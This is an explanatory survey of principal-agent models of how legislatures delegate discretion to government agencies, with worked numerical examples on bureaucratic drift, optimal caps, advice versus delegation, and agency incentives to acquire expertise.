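# How Much Discretion Legislatures Give to Agencies: The Principal-Agent Account

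## Why delegation to agencies is a principal-agent problem

A statute rarely answers every question that arises under it. Legislators leave many of the answers to an agency, a government body such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff usually know the subject far better than the legislators do. Political scientists call this delegation. They study it as a case of a problem familiar from employment and insurance, in which one party gives a task to another who knows more and may want something different.

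### What a statute leaves open

The political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, picture a law as a pyramid of decisions. In the Social Security programme, the decisions at the top are who receives benefits and on what basis, and those at the bottom are when and how to mail the cheques. Congress writes the decisions into law down to some level, and the agency makes the rest. That level varies a great deal. Congress writes tax law in such detail that the executive has little or no leeway, while legislators have good reason to delegate airline safety. Much of the literature tries to explain such differences.

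Agencies fill gaps in statutes with rules, which bind everyone in a class much as a statute does, and with orders, which settle particular cases, such as whether to grant a licence or impose a penalty. They also decide whom to inspect and whom to prosecute. These enforcement choices matter because a limit on a toxic chemical has little effect on a factory that no inspector visits.

In the United States, Congress, the president and the courts can each correct an agency. The House and Senate can pass a new statute, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. It can be as narrow as a rider on a spending bill that bars the agency from spending money to enforce one rule. Congressional committees can summon officials to hearings without anyone else's consent. The president appoints the top officials, can dismiss most of them, and reviews draft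 regulations through the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Courts can annul a decision that goes beyond the statute or skips a required procedure.

### From economics to bureaucracy

Economists worked out the general problem first. For Ross (1973), who gave it an early formal treatment, an agent is a party that acts for another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. His examples included employer and employee, and also the state and the governed. (Economists call this relationship "agency", a usage that has nothing to do with government bodies.)

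In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) distinguished two ways an agent can know more than the principal. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does. A patient cannot tell how diligently a doctor is working, and cannot infer it from the result because recovery depends partly on luck. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but not the information the agent based it on, and so cannot judge whether the agent made the right choice. In one of Arrow's examples, the managers of a production unit in a planned economy know how much it could produce, but have a reason to understate that amount because a low target is easier to meet.

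Both problems occur in government. Legislators cannot observe how thorough a safety inspector is, and they can read a published exposure limit without knowing whether the agency's toxicology supports it. Gehlbach (2013), in *Delegation*, a textbook chapter on the formal models, describes the resulting trade-off: an agency can fit policy to conditions that legislators are poorly equipped to assess, but it may not choose the policy they wanted.

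In Arrow's economic model, the principal controls the agent mainly through a payment rule that ties the agent's fee to observed results. Legislators can cut an agency's budget, but they seldom pay regulators by outcome. They can easily vary how much they let the agency decide, which is probably why political scientists have written much more about discretion than about pay.

*The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), gives three conditions that must hold for a principal to lose by delegating. The agent must be able to act without the principal's informed consent in advance, their interests must conflict, and the principal must be unable to reverse the result without cost. Legislators can therefore safely leave alone an agency that shares their aims, even if they understand little of its work.

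Scholars of bureaucracy came to the principal-agent framework through a theory about budgets. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen treated a government bureau as a firm whose head maximises its budget instead of profit. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe 1983) sets out his equations. The legislature values a quantity of output Q at B = aQ − bQ² and will pay up to that amount. Producing it costs C = cQ + dQ², and only the bureau knows C. The bureau picks the output that brings it the largest budget, provided the budget covers the cost.

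With the illustrative values a = 20, b = 0.5, c = 4 and d = 0.5, the gap between value and cost is widest at 8 units, which the legislature values at 128 and which cost 64 to produce. The budget-maximising bureau produces 16 units, where budget and cost are both 192. Output is double the best level, and the surplus of 64 has disappeared. The doubling does not depend on these numbers, because the best output is (a − c)/[2(b + d)] and the bureau produces (a − c)/(b + d) whenever the need to cover its costs limits output. If costs are low, the bureau stops earlier, at the peak of the budget curve, a/(2b), and spends the leftover money on items such as unnecessary staff. Niskanen concluded that monopoly bureaus make government too large, and he recommended competition and private supply.

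Miller and Moe thought Niskanen's model neglected the legislature's side of the relationship. In the model, the legislature reveals the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the bureau choose. They objected that no sensible buyer would do this, and that legislators make the final decision in the real budget process. Niskanen's answer was that committees packed with a programme's supporters present the full chamber with a large budget to take or leave. Miller and Moe replied that, if so, the fault may lie with how legislators organise themselves. In their own model, growth depends chiefly on how the legislature oversees the bureau and arranges its internal work.

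This left a need for a general account of how a less informed superior deals with a better informed subordinate. Moe's *The New Economics of Organization* (1984) brought principal-agent models to political scientists and explored their implications for public bureaucracy. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast started from the premise that political control of agencies is a principal-agent problem, and asked whether elected officials can reasonably expect agencies to do what the officials intended. The framework has been standard ever since. In *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* (2012), Moe called the progress "astonishing" but complained that technical questions dominated the field and were pushing aside fundamental aspects of bureaucracy.

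### A worked example of drift

Congress is an awkward principal because it has many members and shares lawmaking power with the president. Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, a teaching text on administrative law, discusses whether agencies can exploit disagreements among their overseers. A simple spatial model, in which policies are points on a line, shows how they can.

Each actor in the model has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and likes other policies less the farther they are from it. For example, in a law on a workplace chemical, 0 might mean no limit on exposure and 10 a ban. The House wants 2, the Senate 4 and the president 7. They agree on a statute meant to produce 4, but write it in language general enough for a court to accept other readings. The legislators and president who agreed to the statute are the enacting coalition. The agency that will carry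 it out wants 9.

The agency sets policy at 7. The House and Senate both want to go back to 4, but that takes a new law, and the president, who prefers 7, will veto it. The policy stays at 7 unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override him.

If the agency went all the way to 9, the president would prefer any policy between 5 and 9 to the agency's choice, so the House and Senate could pass a bill just above 5 and he would sign it. If the agency chose 8, they could bring policy back to just above 6. The agency therefore does best by stopping at 7, the closest it can get to its own ideal point without giving the House, Senate and president a reason to act together.

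The move from 4 to 7 is bureaucratic drift, in which an agency moves policy away from what the enacting coalition intended. Coalitional drift is a separate danger, in which later politicians want something other than the original bargain. Epstein and O'Halloran draw the same situation in two dimensions, as a triangle joining the three lawmakers' ideal points. The agency picks the point in the triangle nearest to its own ideal point.

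The drift in this example happens even if nobody hides anything and every legislator understands the chemical as well as the agency's scientists do, because the agency has to satisfy only one of the three lawmakers. As McNollgast points out, how far an agency can move policy depends on how much its principals disagree. Here any policy from 2 to 7 would survive. An agency hostile to regulation could set policy at 2 and rely on the House to block a correction. If the president wanted 5 instead of 7, the zealous agency could set policy no higher than 5.

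The model understates how hard it is for Congress to correct an agency, because it assumes that passing a new law takes no time or effort. In practice, a correction takes floor time, and a single committee can sometimes block the bill. An agency could therefore probably go somewhat past 7 before anyone thought it worth trying to pass a law in response.

### Delegation, discretion and two kinds of control

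Congress could also have written a tighter statute. If the law had required a policy between 3 and 5, the agency would have stopped at 5, because a court would have struck down anything higher, and the president's sympathy would not have helped. Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of a farm law that lets officials set price supports only between 60 and 90 percent of parity, a benchmark price for crops. At the extreme, if Congress had written a benzene limit of one part per million into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor would have had little left to decide.

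Delegation is the authority a legislature gives an agency, and discretion is the authority left after constraints, or more exactly the range of decisions the agency may take without violating its statute or being overruled. Congress can delegate twenty questions to an agency but attach so many deadlines, spending caps and duties to consult that the agency has little discretion on any of them. Counting only the grants of authority would therefore overstate the agency's discretion.

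Scholars have defined the limits of discretion differently. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast defined discretion as any agency choice that no political coalition could overturn, which in the example is everything from 2 to 7. Epstein and O'Halloran object that Congress may want stricter limits than the threat of reversal imposes, and can write them into the statute. Their definition seems more useful because it covers both kinds of limit. It also raises the question of how tight the limits should be, since each one keeps the legislature from using some of the agency's expertise.

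A limit written into the statute is an ex ante control, which legislators set before the agency acts. Other ex ante controls specify the agency's procedures, its place in the government, or the number of political appointees who run it. Ex post controls, used after the agency acts, include monitoring, reward, punishment and reversal. The two can work together, and a threat of punishment may shape conduct even if no one carries it out, as when the agency in the example stops at 7 although no legislator has intervened.

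Lawmakers can correct an agency's execution of a statute ex post only if they reach a new agreement, so drift persists where they no longer agree. Ex ante limits avoid this problem because the coalition imposes them while it still holds together, but legislators must write them when they know least about what the agency will find.

### Surrender or design

Scholars disagree about how to interpret broad delegation. The political scientist Theodore Lowi saw it as a surrender. He thought Congress had structured its early delegations well, as with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, but that later statutes grew open-ended and organised interests gained the influence that legislators had given up. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod argues that Congress could find the time to write detailed laws if it wanted to, and that delegation cuts the link between a legislator's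 vote and the law citizens must obey.

Epstein and O'Halloran take the opposite view. They compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. On their account, legislators keep the decisions where losing control would hurt them most, delegate those they handle badly themselves, and rarely delegate without constraints. A broad statute can therefore be a deliberate choice, made with the means of control already in mind. This disagreement is hard to settle by observing Congress, because an agency that nobody punishes may be either out of control or fully obedient.

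The literature has four main explanations for why legislators give authority to agencies. They may do so to use an agency's expertise, to give its staff a reason to acquire expertise, to make a promise that later politicians will find hard to break, or to let someone else take the blame.

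## Delegating to use an agency's expertise

The most familiar reason for delegating to an agency is its expertise. James Landis, a New Deal regulator, made the classic case for this in *The Administrative Process* (1938). Formal theorists have since asked how far an agency's aims can differ from the legislature's before the legislature is better off deciding without the agency's expertise.

### The standard example

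Suppose a legislature must decide how strictly to limit exposure to a chemical, on a scale from 0, the loosest limit it could ever want, to 1, the strictest. The right limit depends on how dangerous the chemical is. Let t, the state of the world, be the limit the legislature would choose if it understood the toxicology. The legislature knows only that t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

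The agency knows t exactly, but it is more cautious than the legislature and wants t + b. Its bias, b, is the distance between the policy it wants and the one the legislature would want with the same information. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one it wants, so a miss of 0.2 causes four times the loss of a miss of 0.1.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) used this example to study advice, and Holmström (1984) started the literature on optimal delegation with a similar model. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, set out the main results economists have since derived from that model.

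If the legislature decides alone, its best choice is the midpoint, 1/2. Its expected loss is then the variance of t, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the legislature gives the agency a free hand, the agency sets policy at t + b. The legislature then misses its target by b in every state, so it loses b². This is better than deciding alone as long as b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.289. With b = 0.2, the loss is 0.040, about half the loss from deciding alone. With b = 0.3, it is 0.090, and the legislature would do slightly better deciding alone.

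### The best limit on discretion

The legislature can improve on both options by letting the agency decide up to a cap. Suppose the statute forbids any limit stricter than c. The agency then chooses t + b whenever the statute allows it, and c otherwise. The cap binds in every state above c − b.

In those states policy is fixed at c, so the legislature is in effect guessing again, but over the narrower range from c − b to 1. Its best guess is the middle of that range, so c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

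With b = 0.2 the cap is 0.8. The agency gets exactly what it wants in states up to 0.6 and settles for 0.8 in the rest. The legislature's loss has two parts:

- In states below 1 − 2b, it misses by b. These states contribute (1 − 2b)b².
- In states from 1 − 2b to 1, policy stays at 1 − b, and the miss runs evenly from b too strict to b too lax. These states contribute 2b³/3.

The total is b² − 4b³/3. With b = 0.2 this is 0.029, compared with 0.040 under full discretion. With b = 0.3 it is 0.054, so an agency too biased to trust with full discretion is still well worth using. The advantage disappears only at b = 1/2, where the cap is 1/2 and the agency always chooses it, the same policy the legislature would choose by itself.

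The statute needs no floor here because this agency never wants a policy below b. Melumad and Shibano (1991) proved that the range from b to 1 − b is the best the legislature can offer. Anesi and Seidmann report that Melumad and Shibano also showed that no other mechanism for tying policy to the agency's reports does better.

Real statutes often have a floor as well as a cap, as the farm law on price supports did. One explanation is that legislators do not know which way the people running the agency will lean. *Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019) shows that when a constitution's drafters must set limits for future politicians with unknown preferences, the best rule has both a cap and a floor. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet reach the same result for delegation to an executive whose controlling faction can change.

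### Why legislators do not simply ask for advice

The legislature could also ask the agency what t is and then write the limit itself. But if legislators took the agency's report at face value, the agency would report t + b. If they subtracted b, the agency would exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel showed that only vague statements remain credible.

With b = 0.2, the agency can credibly tell the legislature only whether t is below or above 0.1. If the agency says "below", the legislature sets policy at 0.05, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the legislature chooses 0.55. An agency that sees t = 0.1 wants 0.3, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.05 in any lower state and 0.55 in any higher state, so it has no reason to lie. The legislature's expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061, which is better than guessing but worse than letting the agency set policy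 freely.

The same ranking holds more generally. The agency can credibly distinguish N ranges of the state if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and the legislature's loss is then 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. With two or more ranges, the second term is at least b², which is the loss under full delegation, so the legislature loses more by relying on advice. With a bias of 1/4 or more, advice conveys no information.

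| Agency's bias | Legislature decides alone | Legislature takes advice | Agency decides, with a cap at 1 − b | Agency decides freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal should delegate rather than consult unless the agent's bias is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In this example, delegation is better whenever advice would convey any information. Advice lets the legislature correct for the bias, so policy is right on average but only roughly matched to the state. Under delegation, policy follows every change in the state but is always off by b. When b is small, the imprecision of advice causes a much larger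 loss than the bias under delegation. With b = 0.02, advice can distinguish only five ranges of the state, and the resulting loss is about 0.0065, roughly sixteen times the 0.0004 from full delegation.

This assumes that the legislature will not take the decision back. With b = 0.2, an agency that sets policy at 0.7 has revealed that t is 0.5, and legislators would then want to amend the limit to 0.5. If they could easily do so, the agency would expect it, and its decision would amount to advice. Anesi and Seidmann point out that the two problems differ only in timing, because a legislature that delegates commits in advance to how it will respond to whatever the agency might tell it. Slow lawmaking makes that commitment hold, so it lets the legislature use the agency's expertise, even though it also protects an agency that departs from what legislators want.

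### The ally principle and the uncertainty principle

The example yields two predictions, and political scientists have tested both on actual statutes. The first is the ally principle, that a principal gives more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own. In the example, the best range of permitted policies runs from b to 1 − b, where b is the agency's bias, so its width is 1 − 2b. An agency with a bias of 0.1 gets a range of 0.8, one with a bias of 0.4 gets a range of 0.2, and one with a bias of 0.5 or more gets no discretion.

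The term "ally principle" can also refer to the choice of agent. In *Theories of Delegation*, a survey by Bendor, Glazer and Hammond, it means delegating to agents with similar goals. This version also holds in the example, because the loss b² − 4b³/3 rises steadily until b reaches 1/2. In other models, the principle can hold for the choice of agent but fail for the amount of discretion, or the reverse.

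The uncertainty principle is that a principal gives more discretion when it knows less about which policy will work. To derive it, let the state be equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width w instead of 1. The principal's expected loss is now w²/12 if it decides alone and b² − 4b³/(3w) if it delegates with the best cap. The permitted range has a width of w − 2b.

With b = 0.2, doubling w from 1 to 2 raises the legislature's loss from 0.083 to 0.333 if it decides alone, but only from 0.029 to 0.035 if it delegates with a cap. The gain from delegating therefore grows from 0.054 to 0.299, and the permitted range widens from 0.6 to 1.6. An agency with a bias of 0.6 gets no discretion when w = 1 but a range of 0.8 when w = 2. The legislature is still worse off when it knows less, because its loss rises even under capped delegation.

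A legislature prefers giving the agency a free hand to relying on its own guess when b is less than about 0.289 times w, so the ratio of b to w matters more than either number alone. Legislators can therefore have reason to delegate broadly even to an agency they distrust if the field is technical, and may delegate little to an agency they like if they understand the field well.

Laussel and Long find that the best range of discretion widens with uncertainty about conditions in the world but narrows with uncertainty about the agent's preferences. A new regulatory problem can increase both kinds of uncertainty if the legislature must give it to a new agency whose preferences nobody knows. In that case, the theory gives no general answer about whether discretion should rise.

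### How much the principles depend on the assumptions

The squared losses make the legislature risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average outcome. This is a possible reason to delegate, because deciding alone is a gamble, whereas a known agency misses the legislature's preferred outcome by a known amount. But *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz 2004) examined which assumptions the main results need and concluded that few of the results depend on risk aversion.

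The example supports them. If the loss is the distance from the target, the legislature's average loss is 1/4 when it decides alone and b when it delegates fully, so it delegates when b is below 0.25. If the loss is instead the square root of the distance, one large miss adds less loss than two misses half its size, yet the legislature still delegates when b is below about 0.222, compared with 0.289 when the loss is the squared distance. Risk aversion makes delegation somewhat more attractive, but the main reason to delegate is that a well-informed agency with a small bias gets closer to the target.

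Bendor and Meirowitz found that many more results depend on the assumption, which scholars had hardly noticed, that uncertainty is the same for every policy. In the example, the legislature would know all it needs to about every possible limit if it learned a single number. Often legislators know quite well what the existing limit does and are unsure only about limits far from it. If they are content with the existing limit, they can keep it without risk, and their ignorance about the alternatives gives them little reason to delegate. The uncertainty principle is probably most reliable where legislators cannot predict the effects of any option, including doing nothing.

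Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, reports that in Bendor and Meirowitz's analysis the ally principle for appointments holds when agents are fully informed and differ only in their preferences, but can fail when they differ in ability.

Suppose, for example, that one agency has a bias of 0.1 but learns the state only half the time. Otherwise, it sets policy at 0.6, its best guess. If it has full discretion, the legislature's expected loss is about 0.052. With a second agency that has twice the bias but always learns the state, the expected loss is 0.040, so the legislature should choose it despite its larger bias.

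The two versions of the principle can also conflict when agencies have little capacity. Jo reports Huber and McCarty's (2004) finding that a legislature then gives more discretion to the more distant agency, although it would still prefer to have appointed the closer one.

Jo also drops the assumption that an agency has a single ideal point. In her model, a civil servant sets policy and the agency's head can change it only at a cost. Suppose the legislature wants 0, the civil servant wants 5, and the cost is such that the head steps in only if policy is more than 3 away from what the head wants. If the head also wants 0, the civil servant sets policy at 3, the closest to 5 that the head will accept. If the head wants −3, the civil servant sets policy at 0. The legislature therefore does better with a head who disagrees with it, provided the head's disagreement offsets the civil servant's.

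### When the evidence has only a few possible answers

The cap in the standard example also depends on letting t take any value between 0 and 1. Anesi and Seidmann worked out the best limits when only a few states are possible, and these look quite different.

Suppose the toxicology can show only whether the chemical is harmless, moderately dangerous or very dangerous. The three cases are equally likely, and the legislature wants limits of 0, 1/2 and 1 respectively. An agency with a bias of 0.2 wants 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. If the statute permits only 0, 1/2 and 1, the agency chooses the permitted limit closest to the one it wants, which is 0 in the first case, 1/2 in the second and 1 in the third. The legislature therefore gets the limit it wants in every case, even though the agency would prefer a higher one. This works for any bias up to 1/4.

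The statute achieves this by forbidding compromises. If it also allowed 0.2, the agency would take it whenever the chemical was harmless. Anesi and Seidmann compare the ban to a judge's instruction that jurors may convict on a lesser charge only if they agree the defendant committed that offence. Without that instruction, jurors who suspect murder but cannot agree on it might settle on manslaughter.

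With a larger bias, the statute can no longer secure the legislature's preferred policy in every case. For b = 0.3, the best permitted policies are about 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03. For b = 0.4, they are 0.1, 0.7 and 1.1. The top policy in each list is stricter than anything the legislature wants, because if it were lower, the agency would choose it in the moderate case too.

The more biased agency has as many options, over as wide a range. The ally principle therefore fails as a claim about discretion when the change in bias is small, as Anesi and Seidmann (2011) stress in a revised version of their paper. It holds for large changes, since the legislature permits only two policies when b is above 1/2 and only one when b is above 3/4. The legislature always prefers the closer agency, so the appointment version of the principle holds for both small and large changes. For example, the legislature's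 loss is about 0.002 at b = 0.3 and 0.020 at b = 0.4.

The evidence that the uncertainty principle fails when there are few states is weaker. The 2009 version gave a three-state example in which the two outer states each have probability p, so a higher p means more risk. For biases between 1/2 and 1/[2(1 − p)], Anesi and Seidmann calculated the value of delegating as 2bp(1 − 2b + 2bp) and concluded that it falls as p rises if p is small. But a bias is in that range only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(2b), and the expression rises with p for all such values. The example therefore supports the principle, and the abstract of the 2011 revision no longer mentions a failure. According to the 2009 paper, however, Holmström had shown that more risk need not bring more discretion if losses are not quadratic.

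Anesi and Seidmann also found that a legislature may prefer an agency that knows less. Suppose four states, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, are equally likely and the agency's bias is 0.5. The agency cannot tell the two lowest states apart, and the statute permits only 1/3 and 1. In the two lowest states the agency wants 2/3 on average, midway between the options, so it is willing to choose 1/3. In the two highest states it chooses 1. The legislature loses about 0.056.

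A fully informed agency with the same options would choose 1 if it saw that the state was 1/3, because it would then want 0.83. Under the best statute for this agency, the legislature's loss is about 0.076. More detailed knowledge gives a biased agency more chances to depart from what the legislature wants, and for intermediate biases this can outweigh the benefits of knowing more. The paper infers that if political appointees know less than career officials, this does not prove that politicians gave up competence to get loyalty.

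### Delegating so that policy can follow a changing world

In all these models, the agency learns something that the legislature cannot see. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012) shows that legislators can have a reason to delegate even if the agency knows nothing they do not. The argument starts from the premise that a law's effects can change while the law stays the same. Medicare, the US health programme for the elderly, produces different results as the population ages and companies invent new drugs. A tax rule meant to encourage investment in real estate came to let private equity managers pay the lower capital gains rate on their fees. Callander and Krehbiel call this drift. It differs from bureaucratic drift because the effects can change without anyone moving policy.

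Their model has two periods. In the first, the outcome equals the policy. Before the second, a shock that everyone observes moves every policy's outcome up or down by γ, with equal probability. A new law needs the consent of two pivotal legislators, one to the left and one to the right, much as a bill in the US Senate needs enough votes to end a filibuster. If the existing outcome lies between the two pivots' ideal points, any change hurts one of them, so no bill passes, a situation called gridlock.

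In their numerical example, the left pivot wants 0, the right pivot wants 2, the existing policy is 1.5 and γ is 0.5. If the legislature does nothing, the outcome is 1.5 in the first period and either 1 or 2 in the second. With squared losses, the left pivot expects to lose 4.75 over the two periods and the right pivot 0.75.

If they give full authority to an agency that wants 1.5, it sets policy at 1.5 and then offsets the shock, so the outcome is 1.5 in both periods. The left pivot now loses 4.5 and the right pivot 0.5. Each loss has fallen by 0.25, which is γ², so each pivot will tolerate an agency whose ideal point is a little worse for them than 1.5. The left pivot accepts any agency up to about 1.54 and the right pivot any agency down to about 1.39, so they can agree to delegate even though they cannot agree on any change in policy themselves.

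They could not get the same benefit by promising now to adjust the law later, because one of the pivots would block the adjustment. If the shock moves the outcome to 2, the right pivot has exactly what he wants and will block it. If the shock moves the outcome to 1, the left pivot will block it. Delegation works because gridlock also protects the agency. The right pivot will block any bill that would lower the agency's outcome, and the left pivot will block any bill that would raise it. A legislature that could act by simple majority would not need the agency, because its median member could adjust the law after each shock.

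Unlike the argument from expertise, this one depends on risk aversion, as Callander and Krehbiel acknowledge. In their example, every possible outcome lies between the two pivots. If losses rose in simple proportion to distance, each pivot would lose as much on average from a fluctuation around 1.5 as from a steady 1.5, and neither would give up anything to avoid the fluctuation. The argument therefore applies best where swings in outcomes do real damage, as they might in banking or energy supply. It also requires the agency's aims to stay the same. If a new president can install a head who wants 0.5, the pivots face uncertainty about the agency's aims instead.

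Callander and Krehbiel also let the legislature limit the agency's range. In principle, delegation could remove the effect of the shocks completely, but in their model this rarely happens. Legislators who control the agenda can write limits that leave some of the fluctuation in place but shift outcomes in their favour, at the expense of colleagues who still prefer the bill to no bill. A limit in a statute may therefore reflect a conflict among legislators over who gains from delegating, even if none of them distrusts the agency.

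## Giving discretion so that agencies will learn

In the standard example, the agency already knew how dangerous the chemical was. A real agency has to pay to find out, and its officials have little reason to commission a long study if someone else will set the limit regardless of the results. Legislators may therefore grant discretion to give the agency a reason to learn.

Suppose the agency has a bias of 0.2, as before, but starts out knowing no more than the legislature. It can learn t by studying, which takes effort, measured in the same units as its policy losses. With full discretion, the agency sets policy at 0.7 if it doesn't study, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it does study, it gets exactly the policy it wants, so it will study whenever the effort is less than 0.083.

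Now suppose the statute caps the limit at 0.8, the best cap for an agency that already knows t. When t is above 0.6, the agency can no longer set the limit it prefers. Even if it knows t, it expects to lose 0.021, so study reduces its expected loss by only 0.062. If study costs 0.07, the agency learns t without the cap but not with it. Under the cap, it sets the limit at 0.7 without evidence, and the legislature's expected loss is 0.123, more than the 0.083 it would lose by deciding alone.

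A slightly looser cap of 0.86 solves the problem. It makes study worth just over 0.07 to the agency and leaves the legislature with a loss of 0.030, only slightly more than the 0.029 it would lose under the tighter cap if the agency already knew t. If study cost more than 0.083, however, no amount of discretion over this one decision would persuade the agency to do it.

### Formal and real authority

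A superior can also discourage learning by checking too much. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A minister may have formal authority over every licence application, but if she knows nothing about a case, she will probably sign what her official recommends, which gives the official real authority.

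In their model, a principal and an agent must choose among several projects, some bad enough that neither would choose blindly. Each can work to find out what the projects are worth. If the principal succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts it because she would do worse by guessing. The agent's research therefore gives him control only when the principal remains uninformed.

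Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth 1 to her, and the agent's favourite is worth 0.8 to her on average. If she never investigates, the agent works hard enough to succeed with probability 0.9, and she expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If she learns the answer herself with probability 0.3, his research is less likely to matter, so he works less. With a quadratic cost of effort, his chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. She now expects 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.63 × 0.8, or about 0.65, which is less than if she had not investigated. In this example, investigating leaves her better off only if she succeeds more than about 61 percent of the time, even before counting her own effort.

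But she may find it hard to make a credible promise not to investigate. If she expects the agent to work hard, relying on him gives her 0.72 and knowing the answer herself gives her 1, so she is tempted to investigate. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal can make the promise credible by taking on more subordinates than she can supervise closely. A promise to play golf instead would not be credible, because she could skip the game. She can also build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, or give up formal authority altogether. Giving up authority encourages the agent most, but it stops her from overruling him when she knows better.

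Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who finds it difficult to reverse the agent, so she lets small departures from her wishes stand and reverses large ones. Congress is in roughly this position. Because passing a new statute is difficult, officials can be confident that their research will affect policy.

This argument does not apply to every kind of monitoring. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ones in which both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement. In those models, more monitoring improves behaviour. Auditing an official for bribes need not discourage them from studying toxicology.

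### How procedures and courts affect research

Procedures can affect how much research an agency does even if nobody overrules its decisions. Before issuing a new rule, an agency may have to hold hearings, answer comments and assemble a record that will survive judicial review. In *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* (2007), the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson found that making a new rule more work to issue can either raise or lower the agency's incentive to do research, depending on what it would do without that research.

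Suppose an agency values a new rule at 10 if the chemical is dangerous and at −6 if it is harmless, and thinks the two equally likely. If issuing a rule costs nothing, an uninformed agency issues it and expects a gain of 2. An informed agency issues it only when the chemical is dangerous and expects a gain of 5, so studying the chemical is worth 3 to the agency.

If issuing the rule costs 2, an uninformed agency expects a net gain of 0 from it, while an informed agency expects half of 8, or 4. Study is now worth 4, because it saves the agency the cost of issuing a rule that does harm. If issuing the rule costs 4, an uninformed agency does not issue it and an informed agency expects half of 6, or 3, so the value of study falls back to 3. If a study costs 3.5, the agency will commission it when the procedural cost is 2, but not when it is 0 or 4.

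Stricter judicial review, such as a demand for a fuller record, can therefore make an agency that is eager to regulate do more research and produce better evidence. But it can also lead a reluctant agency to do less research and perhaps issue no rule.

### When officials can exceed their limits

So far we have assumed that the agency obeys the statute. Gailmard (2002), in *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making*, lets it choose a policy outside the permitted range, but this takes more money or effort the further it strays. For example, officials might hide what they are doing or hire lawyers to defend it. Surprisingly, he finds that a legislature may want such subversion to be easy, while the agency may want it to be difficult.

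The chemical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agency already knows t, the statute permits only a policy of 0, and exceeding it gives the agency a loss of 0.4 times the square of the excess. The agency weighs that loss against its wish for t + 0.2 and chooses (t + 0.2)/1.4. It sets policy at 0.14 when t is 0, at 0.5 when t is 0.5 and at 0.86 when t is 1. The legislature's loss is about 0.007, far below the 0.029 under the best cap on an obedient agency. The agency's loss from disobeying offsets its bias while still letting policy respond to the facts.

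This arrangement leaves the agency with an expected loss of about 0.164, including what it loses by exceeding the limit, compared with 0.021 under a cap of 0.8 that it cannot break. The agency would be better off if disobeying would hurt it too much to be worth attempting, because the legislature would then have to give it real discretion.

The arrangement also weakens the agency's incentive to learn. If the agency starts out uninformed, it gains only about 0.060 from studying, less than the 0.07 it would have to give up, so it will not study. It will set policy at 0.5 whatever the facts are, and the legislature will do no better than if it had guessed. Legislators can gain from easy subversion only if the agency's knowledge does not depend on the reward for learning that this arrangement takes away.

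### Slackers and zealots

Some expertise takes too much effort to learn for the sake of one decision, so an official will acquire it only if he expects to use it again. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) asked which officials will acquire such expertise when it is much more useful inside an agency than outside it, as with mastery of the agency's records and procedures. An official who acquires it faces what economists call a hold-up problem, because the government may later dismiss him or use his work for a policy he dislikes.

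The model has two types of official. Zealots care about policy, while slackers care only about material rewards. The game has two periods and runs as follows:

1. The legislature decides how far the official may move policy from its default.
2. The official, who alone knows his type, decides whether to pay for expertise and then makes policy.
3. He decides whether to stay or take a better-paid job elsewhere. If he wants to stay, he keeps his post with a fixed probability, which represents job security.
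4. The legislature sets discretion for the second period. It knows whether the official is an expert but not whether he is a zealot.

A slacker gains nothing from better policy, so he never makes the effort to acquire expertise and leaves for a higher wage elsewhere. A zealot without expertise also leaves, because a successor would do no worse. A zealot with expertise stays if he values his control over policy more than the wage he gives up.

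The legislature gives no discretion to officials it expects to remain ignorant, since they would only move policy towards their own preferences. It gives experienced officials at least as much discretion as newcomers, because everyone who stays is an expert and a newcomer may be a slacker. The legislature does not have to promise discretion in advance as a reward for expertise, because it will want an official to have discretion once he becomes an expert.

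In the chemical example, suppose the official has a free hand in both periods. Informed policy is worth 0.083 to him in each period. Suppose also that expertise costs 0.11, the outside job pays 0.01 more, and one in five successors is a zealot who would also acquire expertise. By staying, he gains four-fifths of 0.083 minus the lost 0.01, or about 0.057. He will therefore acquire expertise only if his chance of keeping the job is at least 0.47.

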